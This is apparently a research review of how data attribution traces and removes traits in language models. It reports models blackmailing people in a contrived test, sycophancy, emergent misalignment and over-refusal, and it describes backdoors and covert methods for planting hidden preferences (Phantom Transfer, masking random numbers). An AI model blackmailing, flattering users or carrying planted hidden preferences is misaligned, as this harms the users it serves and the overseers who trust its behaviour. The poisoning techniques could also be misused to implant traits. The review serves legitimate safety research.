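Even an accurate forecast may not justify the compute it requires. Developers can choose data with a quality classifier, with perplexity under a small model, or with a mixture regression, all of which can take much less compute than calculating gradients for a whole corpus. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper without new experiments, Matlin and colleagues propose comparing attribution with these methods at equal total compute. Attribution's total includes its index, scores and trial runs, and the other methods may use the same amount of compute for extra training or for trying more mixtures. Matlin and colleagues accept that their case fails if rules derived from attribution don't outperform the alternatives on new data in this test.

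They argue that attribution's best chance is to find a reusable property of good data, which a low-compute filter could then select for without new gradients. Their main example is a study by Coalson and colleagues of toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Penalising about 2% of tokens during pretraining cut it by a factor of 4 to 10, and the tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters. But the larger models trained on the same text, and the study does not show whether a low-compute token classifier would have done as well for the same total compute.

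Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK scores from stand-ins to select pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model, which then did much better on two benchmarks than one trained on the same amount of random data. Scoring the pool of 160 billion tokens with a single 125-million-parameter stand-in took about 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, six times as many as training the 760-million-parameter model. At equal total compute, the random-data model could have been larger and trained for longer, which would have made it harder to beat.

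The trade-off improves for a bigger target, because scoring takes the same amount of compute. They estimate that the scores would add only about 5% to the compute needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters. But that model would use nearly 4,000 times as much training compute as the stand-in, and in their experiments the benefit of selection began to shrink when the gap reached a factor of four.

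## Forecasting traits planted by a known part of the data

Developers usually choose data to lower a model's loss or raise its benchmark score, but they also want to know whether the data will make the model more likely to flatter users, refuse requests or give harmful advice. Each of these is a trait, a tendency that shows across many prompts, and forecasting a trait takes an extra step.

### Turning a trait into a measured quantity

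Researchers usually measure a trait by letting the model answer a set of prompts freely and having a second language model judge each answer. The result is the share of answers that show the trait, or the judge's average score. Gradient methods, however, require the measured quantity φ to be differentiable, as *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) specifies. A judged rate over a batch of sampled answers isn't differentiable, because a tiny change in the parameters either leaves every sampled word the same or swaps one word for another. The expected rate over all possible answers does have a gradient, but estimating it takes a great many samples.

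Forecasters therefore substitute a smoother number. A common choice is the average log-probability of some chosen answers,

φ = (1/*m*) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are *m* prompts and each yᵢ is an answer that shows the trait.

This number can change a lot while the judged rate stays the same. Suppose the chosen answer is a flattering reply of 20 words, and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. A change in the data raises that to 0.6. The reply's log-probability rises by 3.6, which makes the reply 38 times as likely. But its probability has only gone from about one in a million to one in 27,000, so it would almost never appear among 1,000 sampled answers. Unless other flattering replies also became more likely, the judged rate would stay the same. The judged rate can also change while this number stays the same, if the new data teach the model to flatter in words that the forecaster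 didn't choose.

Averaging over many prompts and answers makes φ depend less on wording, as does subtracting the score for a contrasting answer, which Sindlinger and colleagues did with their incorrect sentences. Even then, converting a predicted fall of 0.3 in φ into a predicted rate requires measuring how the two are related. Researchers who plant traits mostly skip that conversion. They use attribution scores to rank training examples, then check whether the top-ranked examples include the data that caused the trait.

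### Influence on an internal direction

Kowal and colleagues replace the output with something inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A trait often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which researchers can find by subtracting the average activations on answers without the trait from the average on answers with it. If **v** is that direction, the dot product of **v** with the activations, f_v, measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts f_v where the loss on a test answer would normally go:

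score(z) = ∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Nothing else changes, including the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature.

Kowal and colleagues illustrate their motive with a fine-tuned model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer recommended violence, but also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. They grouped the training data by theme and added up the influence of each group. An ordinary influence function gave high scores to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave high scores to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

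For the main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on four small datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Narrow data of this kind can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated prompts. A judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. The researchers then ranked the training examples with each method, removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples, and fine-tuned again.

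Deleting the highest-ranked examples generally lowered the trait score, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset and trait. Fine-tuning on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than fine-tuning on the full dataset did. With insecure code, Qwen scored near 1 after fine-tuning on the full dataset and about ten times higher after fine-tuning on the selected examples. Part of that rise may come from the selected examples being almost all bad, while half of the full dataset was harmless.

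Insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned at all, so there the right forecast was that no deletion would matter.

The comparison also slightly favours Concept Influence, because its direction summarises many examples of the trait, while the influence function uses the loss on a handful of answers. Kowal and colleagues took those answers from the fine-tuned model itself, choosing the ones that showed the trait most strongly. Both gradient methods therefore need a model that already has the trait. The two methods used the same training gradients and curvature, but their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, so the choice of measured quantity alone reordered much of the data.

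In a smaller experiment, they looked for the source of a backdoor in a language model with 33 million parameters. They found the direction by comparing the model's internal features before and after the tainted fine-tuning, without using any knowledge of the trigger. Their recall of the tainted examples in the top ten was about 96%. This suggests someone could trace a planted behaviour before knowing what it is, at least in a very small model.

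### Persona vectors: a forecast before fine-tuning

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues had already used such directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to pick out fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted character. Their score, the projection difference, needs only the original model:

score = **v** · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here a(x, y) is the activation on a training prompt x with its training response y, and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. A large positive score means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on that response should push the model towards the trait.

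Suppose a training response that recommends skipping insulin has a projection of 3.0 on the "evil" direction and the model's own answer has 0.5, a difference of 2.5. A villain's speech in a short story might also have a projection of 3.0, but if the model's own speech would have 2.9, the difference is only 0.1. The vector filter, a score that takes less compute, leaves out the model's own answer. It gives both responses 3.0, so it can flag text that would hardly change the model.

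Kowal and colleagues show how these scores follow from Concept Influence if one simplifies it enough. Write J for the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and g for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Then:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes **v**ᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g.
2. Replace J_test J_trainᵀ with the identity too, which leaves **v** · g.
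3. Replace g, up to its sign, with the gap between the activations on the training response and on the model's own answer.

The second step is drastic because it removes the matrix J_test J_trainᵀ, which describes how a parameter change made for the training prompt alters the activations on the test prompt. Without this matrix, the score doesn't depend on the test prompt, and the forecast rests on the assumption that training changes the activations on all other prompts in the same way as on the training prompts.

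That assumption held best when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, both projection scores beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions. On the faulty mathematics, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. For sycophancy, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice.

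The simpler scores take far less time. These are the figures for 1,000 examples of the opinions dataset:

| Method | Needs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The fine-tuned model and its gradients | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | The same, plus a direction | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | The original model, a direction and one new answer per prompt | 142 |
| Vector filter | The original model and a direction | 57 |

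At these rates, a million examples would take about 13 days with either gradient method and 16 hours with the vector filter. The gradient figures don't include the time needed to build the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on data with nothing planted in it, the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of the collection is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same MT-Bench score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, therefore did best here. But the whole effect was less than two points, and some of the reduction probably came from training on less data, because the "evil"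 score rose with the amount of data used.

### Planted sentiment and training noise

An influence score from a single training run may reflect chance. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping only the positions of two images in the training order. The same image received a high score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

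Averages can also hide a difference that matters. Removing one example might raise accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, which gives the same mean effect. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell from the results whether the example was in the training set. They express this as a number μ, the distance between two bell curves in units of their standard deviation. μ is 0 if the results look the same either way, and about 2 if the best threshold gives 16% false alarms and 16% misses.

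Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retraining runs. The f-INE estimator instead estimates it during one run, alongside an auxiliary model that it uses to cancel shared trends. At each of 100 checkpoints, it computes how closely the gradient on a test question matches the gradients on a random batch that includes the example, and does the same for a batch without it. It then tries many thresholds for separating the two sets of 100 numbers and keeps the largest μ. LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, starts from similar gradient comparisons but only averages them.

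To test f-INE on a trait, Panda and colleagues used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with high-quality responses. For each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion, they added 50 instructions whose responses had a negative slant, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on the result. They then measured the slant with ten questions per topic, each offering a negative and a positive answer. Negative answers increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with a model trained on clean data. Each figure depends on only a few answers, but the change is large enough to show that the planted responses worked.

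The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. f-INE's scores also varied less across three training seeds, and their average coefficient of variation was 64% lower than that of LESS. One planted example, a story about Biden's childhood, had only a faint slant. f-INE gave it a score of 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, while LESS gave it 0.04. The average gradient match was about the same with and without the story, but a few checkpoints had very high matches.

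Relying on such rare checkpoints can also turn noise into a high score, because keeping the largest of many estimates favours extreme ones. The recall figures suggest that the signal outweighed this noise here, but they don't show what deleting the high-scoring examples would achieve. Removing the top 20% would take out roughly 200 examples, about 30 of them planted, and leave about 20 planted ones behind. Retraining would be needed to find out whether those 20 are enough to keep the slant. μ measures how detectable an effect is, not how much sentiment changes.

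### Phantom Transfer: dropping or swapping responses

The slanted responses about Biden mention him, which is a clue to the planted trait. Phantom Transfer, a method from an earlier paper of the same name, removes this clue. A "teacher" model instructed to favour some person or country answers ordinary prompts, and a filter deletes responses that openly mention that person or country. A "student" model trained on the remaining responses still acquires the preference.

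*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) used these datasets to test attribution when the signal is subtle and spread over many documents. The numbers that follow come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written commentary on the paper, so they are less certain than the researchers' own figures. The preferences concerned Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, and each of the 4,000 tainted responses was paired with a clean response to the same prompt, written without the preference.

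Rosser and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which responses to change. MAGIC differentiates through the whole fine-tuning run, an LLM judge reads the responses, and random choice serves as the baseline. They either dropped the chosen responses or swapped them for their clean counterparts, then retrained the student. MAGIC and the judge reduced the preference most, and swapping generally worked better than dropping. Swapping also helped when the responses were chosen at random, so part of its benefit came from adding clean data.

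The arithmetic of a forecast explains why. Suppose a tainted response raises the measured quantity by 0.002 and its clean twin lowers it by 0.003. Dropping the response lowers the total by 0.002, and swapping it lowers the total by 0.005. The best responses to drop needn't be the best ones to swap, because the second choice also depends on the twins. Rosser and colleagues built a variant called SwapMagic for choosing swaps. The table shows how often the student mentioned the subject after they swapped 1% of the tainted responses, at most 40 of them:

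| How they chose the responses | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No swaps | 63% |
| Random choice | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Compared with random choice, MAGIC's selection accounts for 24 points of the fall and the judge's for 7. MAGIC's effect is strikingly large for so few responses. Since 99% of the tainted responses were still in the data, MAGIC can't have removed the source of the preference. A few responses probably had an outsized effect on that training run. If so, the same 40 might have much less effect under a new seed, as happened with MAGIC's rankings in the pretraining experiments of Lee and colleagues.

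The ranking also worked in reverse, when Rosser and colleagues started from clean data and replaced half of the responses with tainted ones. The mention rate was 66% when SwapMagic chose the replacements, 9% with MAGIC, 5% with the judge and 0% with random choice. A random half of the tainted data had no visible effect, although the full set gave a rate of 63%. The mention rate is therefore not proportional to the amount of tainted data, and a forecast that adds up small effects on φ would need a steep curve to convert the sum into a rate.

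The methods were slow and expensive to run even at this scale, and would be hard to apply to a frontier model.

### Changing a preference by masking random numbers

An LLM judge or a keyword search can look for signs of a trait when the data consist of readable text. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used random numbers instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 19,990 prompts that ask for a list of numbers to be continued, and drew every number in the replies at random between 0 and 999, so the replies contained no planted message. They controlled only which numbers counted in the loss.

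The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a student on all the numbers.
2. Compute φ's gradient from 50 one-word questions about the model's favourite animal. For elephants, this is the average gradient for answering "elephant", scaled to unit length, minus the average for 16 other animals.
3. Score each number in the replies by the dot product of its own gradient with that one, without any correction for curvature.
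4. Fine-tune a new student from the original model, masking some of the numbers so that they don't count in the loss.

They then asked each student 200 differently worded questions about its favourite animal. The original model chose the elephant 17% of the time. When they masked the 27% of numbers predicted to reduce this rate the most, it rose to 80%. Masking the numbers predicted to increase it brought it close to zero, and masking numbers at random left it between 18% and 21%. Each figure is an average over five seeds.

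The random control matters because fine-tuning on any data can shift a model's answers to questions about its favourite things, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns. The same post warns against reporting only the traits that transferred, and Long and Paulo give results for all 17 animals. Cat rose from 2% to 54%, lion from 13% to 47%, and wolf from 4% to 45%. Snake, dragon and orangutan reached only 6% to 8%. Polar bear hardly changed, which may be because the questions asked for a single word and its name has two.

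The effect grew with the share of numbers masked, up to a point:

| Share of numbers masked | 1% | 10% | 27% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant answers | 22% | 50% | 80% | 92% | 83% |

Long and Paulo also split the ranking into ten equal groups and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily, from 1% with the most pro-elephant group masked to 50% with the most anti-elephant group masked. This is a stricter check than counting planted examples near the top, because it shows that the middle of the ranking was also in roughly the right order. Resemblance can't explain the result, since random numbers have no meaning related to elephants, so the gradients must have contained information about what training on each number would do.

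When Long and Paulo scored the numbers with the original model instead of the trained student, masking the anti-elephant numbers raised the rate to only 25–28%. Masking the pro-elephant numbers still lowered the rate, to 12% with a tenth of the numbers masked. The most effective numbers also differed between models, even those built by the same recipe with different seeds and data orders. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and don't know why the method works.

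### Why a planted source is easier to trace

All these researchers knew which trait to look for, and most knew which data had caused it. That data also made up half of each of Kowal and colleagues' datasets and every response in the Phantom Transfer sets. At those proportions, many examples push the model the same way, so even a noisy score finds plenty of them. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found the combined signal so strong that comparing a dataset's average ordinary text embedding with that of a clean model's answers almost always put a word related to the hidden subject among the 20 closest candidates. The paper also points out that a realistic dataset might be only partly tainted, or tainted in several directions at once.

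A planted preference may also be simple inside the model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied student models that pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated text. In two open models, a single vector added to the activations accounted for the transfer. Methods that measure one direction suit such a trait. They may be less suited to a habit such as refusing too often, which could have several causes that each work differently.

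When a trait has no planted source, it is hard even to choose which data to change. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found small sets of prompts for which replacing the teacher's responses removed an unwanted trait, while dropping the prompts did not. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, reproduced this with a student model that had learned from another model's answers to resort to blackmail, which it did in 25.8% of runs of a contrived test. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts among 20,000 left the rate at 26.2%, but having a different model answer them cut it to 8.7%. The role-play responses were evidently not the only source of the trait, since the student acquired it just as strongly without them. A forecast could therefore correctly predict that deletion would change nothing, yet fail to identify the most useful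 intervention, which was to replace the responses.

Barlark quotes Rosser and colleagues as calling Phantom Transfer "an unrealistically favourable proxy task" because the effect of changing the data is unusually easy to estimate there. Their preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed.

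## Forecasting traits that ordinary assistant training produces

Most of a chat model's habits emerge unplanned during supervised fine-tuning on a large and varied dataset, and it's rarely obvious which examples are responsible, or whether any particular ones are. Forecasts about these habits have done much worse than forecasts about deliberately planted ones. In a test on seven unplanned habits, deleting the documents that attribution methods ranked highest usually changed the habit no more than deleting the same number at random.

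### Seven habits of a fine-tuned OLMo model

Rosser and Lee (2026) describe this test in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a research post from a project that Josh Engels and Neel Nanda supervised. They used OLMo 3 7B, which Ai2 "mid-trained" between pretraining and SFT on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and written-out reasoning.

Rosser and Lee needed to retrain the model repeatedly, so they built a version of the SFT stage that uses less compute. They added small matrices to the mid-trained model and trained only those, on a 1% sample of the SFT data (about 25,000 examples). A judge rated 49% of the resulting model's answers as usable, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for Ai2's published model.

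They then looked for habits that the mid-trained model seemed to lack, partly with SURF, an automated search for misplaced behaviour that Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Chunky Post-Training*. They settled on seven:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
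- giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

Each habit had 100 test questions and a scoring rubric, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied. Four kinds of method scored every training document for each habit:

| Method | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence function | The document's estimated effect on the model's behaviour on a set of target queries |
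| Probe | How far the model's activations on the document lie along a direction that separates invented responses with the habit from ones without it |
| Activation shift | How far fine-tuning moved the activations on the document in the same direction as on questions that bring out the habit |
| LLM judge | A rating from −5 to 5 by Gemini 3 Flash, which read the document |

Only the EK-FAC score comes from a formula for the effect of changing an example's weight. The other scores identify documents that look related to the habit, so using them to choose which documents to delete assumes that related documents cause the habit.

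### Deleting the highest-ranked documents

For each habit, Rosser and Lee deleted the 10% of documents that each method ranked highest, fine-tuned again from the mid-trained model, and repeated the questions. They did the same with the top 25%, and compared both with random deletions of equal size. Refusal fell clearly, and it fell most when the probe or the judge chose the documents. For most of the other habits, no method beat random deletion.

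The most surprising case is the habit of validating feelings. Only 50 of the 25,000 documents (about 0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Yet deleting 2,500 documents chosen for this habit did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Deleting the 50 documents that match the keywords would be a more direct test, because the ranking used to choose the 2,500 may have missed some of them.

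Deleting the documents that the probe chose for ethical frameworks greatly reduced that habit, but the training run had failed. The resulting model scored like the mid-trained one on all the other habits too, so it had hardly become an assistant. In another experiment, Rosser and Lee removed more and more of the documents that the judge had ranked highest for both-sides framing. The habit declined, but just as fast as when they removed random documents.

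With 100 answers per model, the study can detect only large effects. If a habit appears in half of the answers, sampling alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points would go unnoticed. Variation between training runs adds further error.

For most of these habits, the right forecast was that deleting one tenth of the data would have about the same effect as deleting another. The experiment tested only EK-FAC's ranking of the documents, which can't express that forecast. EK-FAC also gives each document a predicted effect, and adding these up for the deleted documents would have shown whether the method correctly predicted almost no change or wrongly predicted a large one.

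### A control with a known source

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, and fine-tuning on the harmless half did not. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete:

| Who or what chose the deletions | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
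|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| The true labels | 0 | 0% |

EK-FAC barely improved on random choice. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the 1.8-point gap between the two is about one standard error. EK-FAC deleted more of the finance examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. Either EK-FAC missed the examples that mattered most or the two training runs differed by chance.

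The probe and the judge passed the control easily, so it is harder to blame the methods for their failures on the OLMo habits. But the control was easy because the cause made up half of the data and concerned a single subject, whereas the cause of an ordinary habit might be 50 documents or a faint tendency in all of them. Also, only the rubric in the judge's instructions changed from habit to habit. The rest always told it to look for deference, hedging and uncritical agreement, which are poor clues to where a model learned a habit such as using bold text.

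### Habits that appear after training on code

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone and, separately, on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the both-sides framing. The habits of using bold text and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase.

Adding data confirmed what deletion had suggested about refusal. Refusal returned when the model was fine-tuned on the coding problems plus the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for it. It was stronger than in the model fine-tuned on everything except the top 10% of documents for refusal.

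Rosser and Lee suspect that the mid-trained model already had most of the other habits, as features of an assistant character that it could play but often dropped. If so, fine-tuning on almost any chat data elicits these habits by making the model play the character more reliably. The model learns other habits from the fine-tuning data itself.

They tested this by comparing the mid-trained model with the fine-tuned one under fairer conditions. In one version, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", as it often did itself, and in another they counted only its usable answers. These changes moved its scores towards those of the fine-tuned model and closed the gap completely for some habits, but not for bold text, refusal or the validation of feelings. They also took answers in which Ai2's published model showed a habit, cut them off just before it appeared, and had both models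 continue. For most habits the mid-trained model could carry on in the same way, but refusal and the validation of feelings again seemed to be taught.

Deleting training data can't always remove a taught habit. Refusing requests and validating feelings both passed the tests for being taught, but only refusal changed clearly when the data was filtered.

### Objections and a replication

Several readers questioned the study in its comments. One objection was about scope, because "data filtering" often refers to filtering pretraining data. The authors agreed that their results provide no evidence about pretraining.

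Another reader pointed out that OLMo's mid-training data already contains a lot of reasoning data similar to the SFT set, including Tülu 3, an earlier instruction dataset that Ai2 reused in the SFT data, so the boundary between the two stages is blurred. Rosser and Lee agreed, and said this was why they repeated some experiments on the model from before mid-training. They had to fine-tune that model for four times as long to get a coherent assistant, which showed mostly the same habits. They tried filtering for two of these habits, both-sides framing and the validation of feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better than in the earlier experiments, especially for the validation of feelings at 10%. But models that scored lower on a habit often scored lower as assistants too, so part of the improvement may be a loss of general ability.

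The most specific challenge concerned a test in which Rosser and Lee removed the double asterisks that mark bold from the training documents and found that the model used bold in as many answers as before. The test involves no attribution method, so it seemed to be strong evidence that the habit doesn't depend on visible examples. One reader attempted a quick replication with Claude and reported that removing the bold from the right documents did reduce the model's use of bold. The reader thought the original experiment had changed only the coding data. The reader also couldn't reproduce the starting point. In the original figures, bold text rose from 29% to 96% of answers, but in the replication the model used it in 69% before any fine-tuning, perhaps because the questions differed. The reader warned that the replication might be wrong in subtle ways and asked for the code.

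Until someone settles this, the bold-text result is weak evidence. The two parts of the replication also support different conclusions. A starting rate of 69% would mean that fine-tuning taught less of the habit than it seemed to, while a successful removal would mean that the examples mattered.

### A habit that a few hundred examples caused

Some unplanned habits have a small, identifiable source. Murray and colleagues found one in Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 whose 940,000 SFT examples are public. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model denies that he did. The SFT data include about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each paired with a response that corrects the premise. The model had learned to reject questions of this form even when the premise was true.

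Retraining with fewer of these examples reduced the false denials, as did adding questions of the same form with true premises. Every retrained model still rejected more than 90% of the false premises, so these changes did little harm to the intended behaviour.

The source made up about 0.03% of the data, far less than the tenth or quarter that Rosser and Lee removed. But this habit has a narrow trigger, and little else in the dataset would teach a model to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod. A habit such as presenting both sides could come from many kinds of text.

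Murray and colleagues find such sources by comparing descriptions of text, without gradients. Their tool, TURF, uses a language model to describe every training prompt and response. It then finds the responses that resemble the faulty one and counts which features their prompts share. They test the suspected cause by retraining.

### Rewriting responses instead of deleting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influence functions choose the wrong examples or whether deleting the chosen examples is the wrong way to use them. They studied abstention, the habit of declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture.

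The measured quantity was a stand-in of the usual kind, the average log-probability of short abstaining answers to 300 questions. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and took 1,600 from each end, or 2.5% of the data. The top-ranked examples were those predicted to strengthen abstention, and the bottom-ranked ones those predicted to weaken it. Each group then went through four changes, with a fresh fine-tuning run for each:

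1. Delete the examples.
2. Double their weight in the loss.
3. Keep the prompts but replace the responses with statements that the model can't answer.
4. Keep the prompts but replace the responses with promises to comply, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

They made the same changes to random sets of examples, and kept the order of the data fixed.

Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither reliably beat the same change to random examples, and some effects went the wrong way. Changing the number of examples or the size of the weight didn't produce a regular pattern either. Rewriting moved abstention strongly in whichever direction the new responses pointed, and rewriting more examples generally moved it further. This table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, after the selected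 responses had become abstentions:

| Model | No change | Random examples | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples raised abstention by 13 points more than rewriting random ones. It also made the model decline more questions that have answers, and the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions fell from 77% to 68%.

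### Good targets, poor forecasts

These results support using influence scores to select examples, but not to forecast the effects of changing them. An example's score forecasts the effects of doubling its weight and of deleting it, and both changes failed. The effect of rewriting an example, like that of the Phantom Transfer swaps, also depends on the new response, which didn't exist when Luo and colleagues ranked the examples.

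Suppose two prompts have original responses with influences of +0.3 and −0.3, and an abstaining response to either would have +0.5. Rewriting the response to abstain adds 0.2 for the first prompt and 0.8 for the second. Rewriting the second helps more because its original response answered a question the model should have declined. In three of the four models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples did have the larger final effect. Luo and colleagues also recalculated the scores with the new responses, and the scores of the examples originally predicted to weaken abstention changed sign.

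Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, so a large positive or negative score indicated relevance. In a comparison on OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by the absolute size of the score worked about as well as using its sign when the new responses were abstentions. Both methods did better than TRAK, plain gradient similarity and a probe for unanswerable questions. The sign forecasts whether an example helps or hurts, but it added little in this comparison.

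Noise could still partly explain why deletion failed. Removing 2.5% of the data may have changed abstention too little to measure, in which case a forecast of a tiny effect would have been correct. Luo and colleagues compared the directions of the predicted and actual changes, not their sizes. But a real effect should have been easier to see with larger weights and larger groups, and it wasn't.

The rankings partly carried over between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones. In the three other models, rewriting examples selected using the smallest model generally worked better than rewriting random ones, so a developer might find where to intervene without calculating influence on the large model.

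### The same test on safety refusal

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B early in its fine-tuning. These are scores on three of their safety benchmarks, where higher is safer:

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 93.7 | 84.1 |
| Delete the top-ranked | 78.4 | 94.7 | 82.5 |
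| Delete random ones | 76.3 | 92.1 | 80.6 |
| Turn the top-ranked into refusals | 88.0 | 95.2 | 85.9 |
| Turn random ones into refusals | 79.5 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| Turn the top-ranked into compliance | 33.4 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Turn random ones into compliance | 34.6 | 67.7 | 63.1 |

Deleting the examples predicted to support refusal should have weakened refusal more than deleting random examples. Instead, random deletion weakened it more on all three benchmarks and on two others that test resistance to harmful requests. The differences are only one to three points and may be noise, but they don't support the forecast.

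Rewriting examples worked again, but it mattered less consistently which examples were rewritten. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples to show compliance did almost as much damage as rewriting the top-ranked ones.

Luo and colleagues also report a drawback. Changing the top-ranked responses to refusals lowered the score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, from 51.6 to 25.2. They interpret this drop as a serious risk of refusing too much. But changing those responses to compliance also lowered the score to 25.2, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model refuses too much or too little.

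Rosser and Lee did reduce refusal by deleting training data, but they deleted at least four times as large a share of it, and the most effective choices of what to delete came from a probe and a judge. Refusal therefore seems to depend on examples that can be identified, but EK-FAC doesn't rank them well enough for a small deletion to have much effect.

### Changing the teacher in Gemini's fine-tuning

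According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, most of the safety-relevant traits of Gemini, a commercial model family, seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other model families. A commenter suggested that the reason may be that Gemini's safety training by reinforcement learning is weak.

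Filtering SFT data often fails to remove a trait, although it should work if SFT causes the trait. Engels and Nanda investigated why, using three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes disputes that the year is 2026, resorts to blackmail in a contrived test, and expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT set and varied only which model wrote the responses. When the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. It largely did neither when trained on OLMo's original responses, which came from two other models. When Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 were the teachers, the students' scores still tended to follow their teachers'. The responses were therefore the main cause of both traits. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to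 OLMo's, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

Engels and Nanda then changed the teacher for small groups of prompts. For doubts about the date, they used the 734 prompts for which either teacher's response mentioned a date:

| Responses on the 734 date prompts | Responses on all other prompts | Does the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Yes |
| OLMo | Gemini | No |
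| None, prompts dropped | Gemini | Yes |

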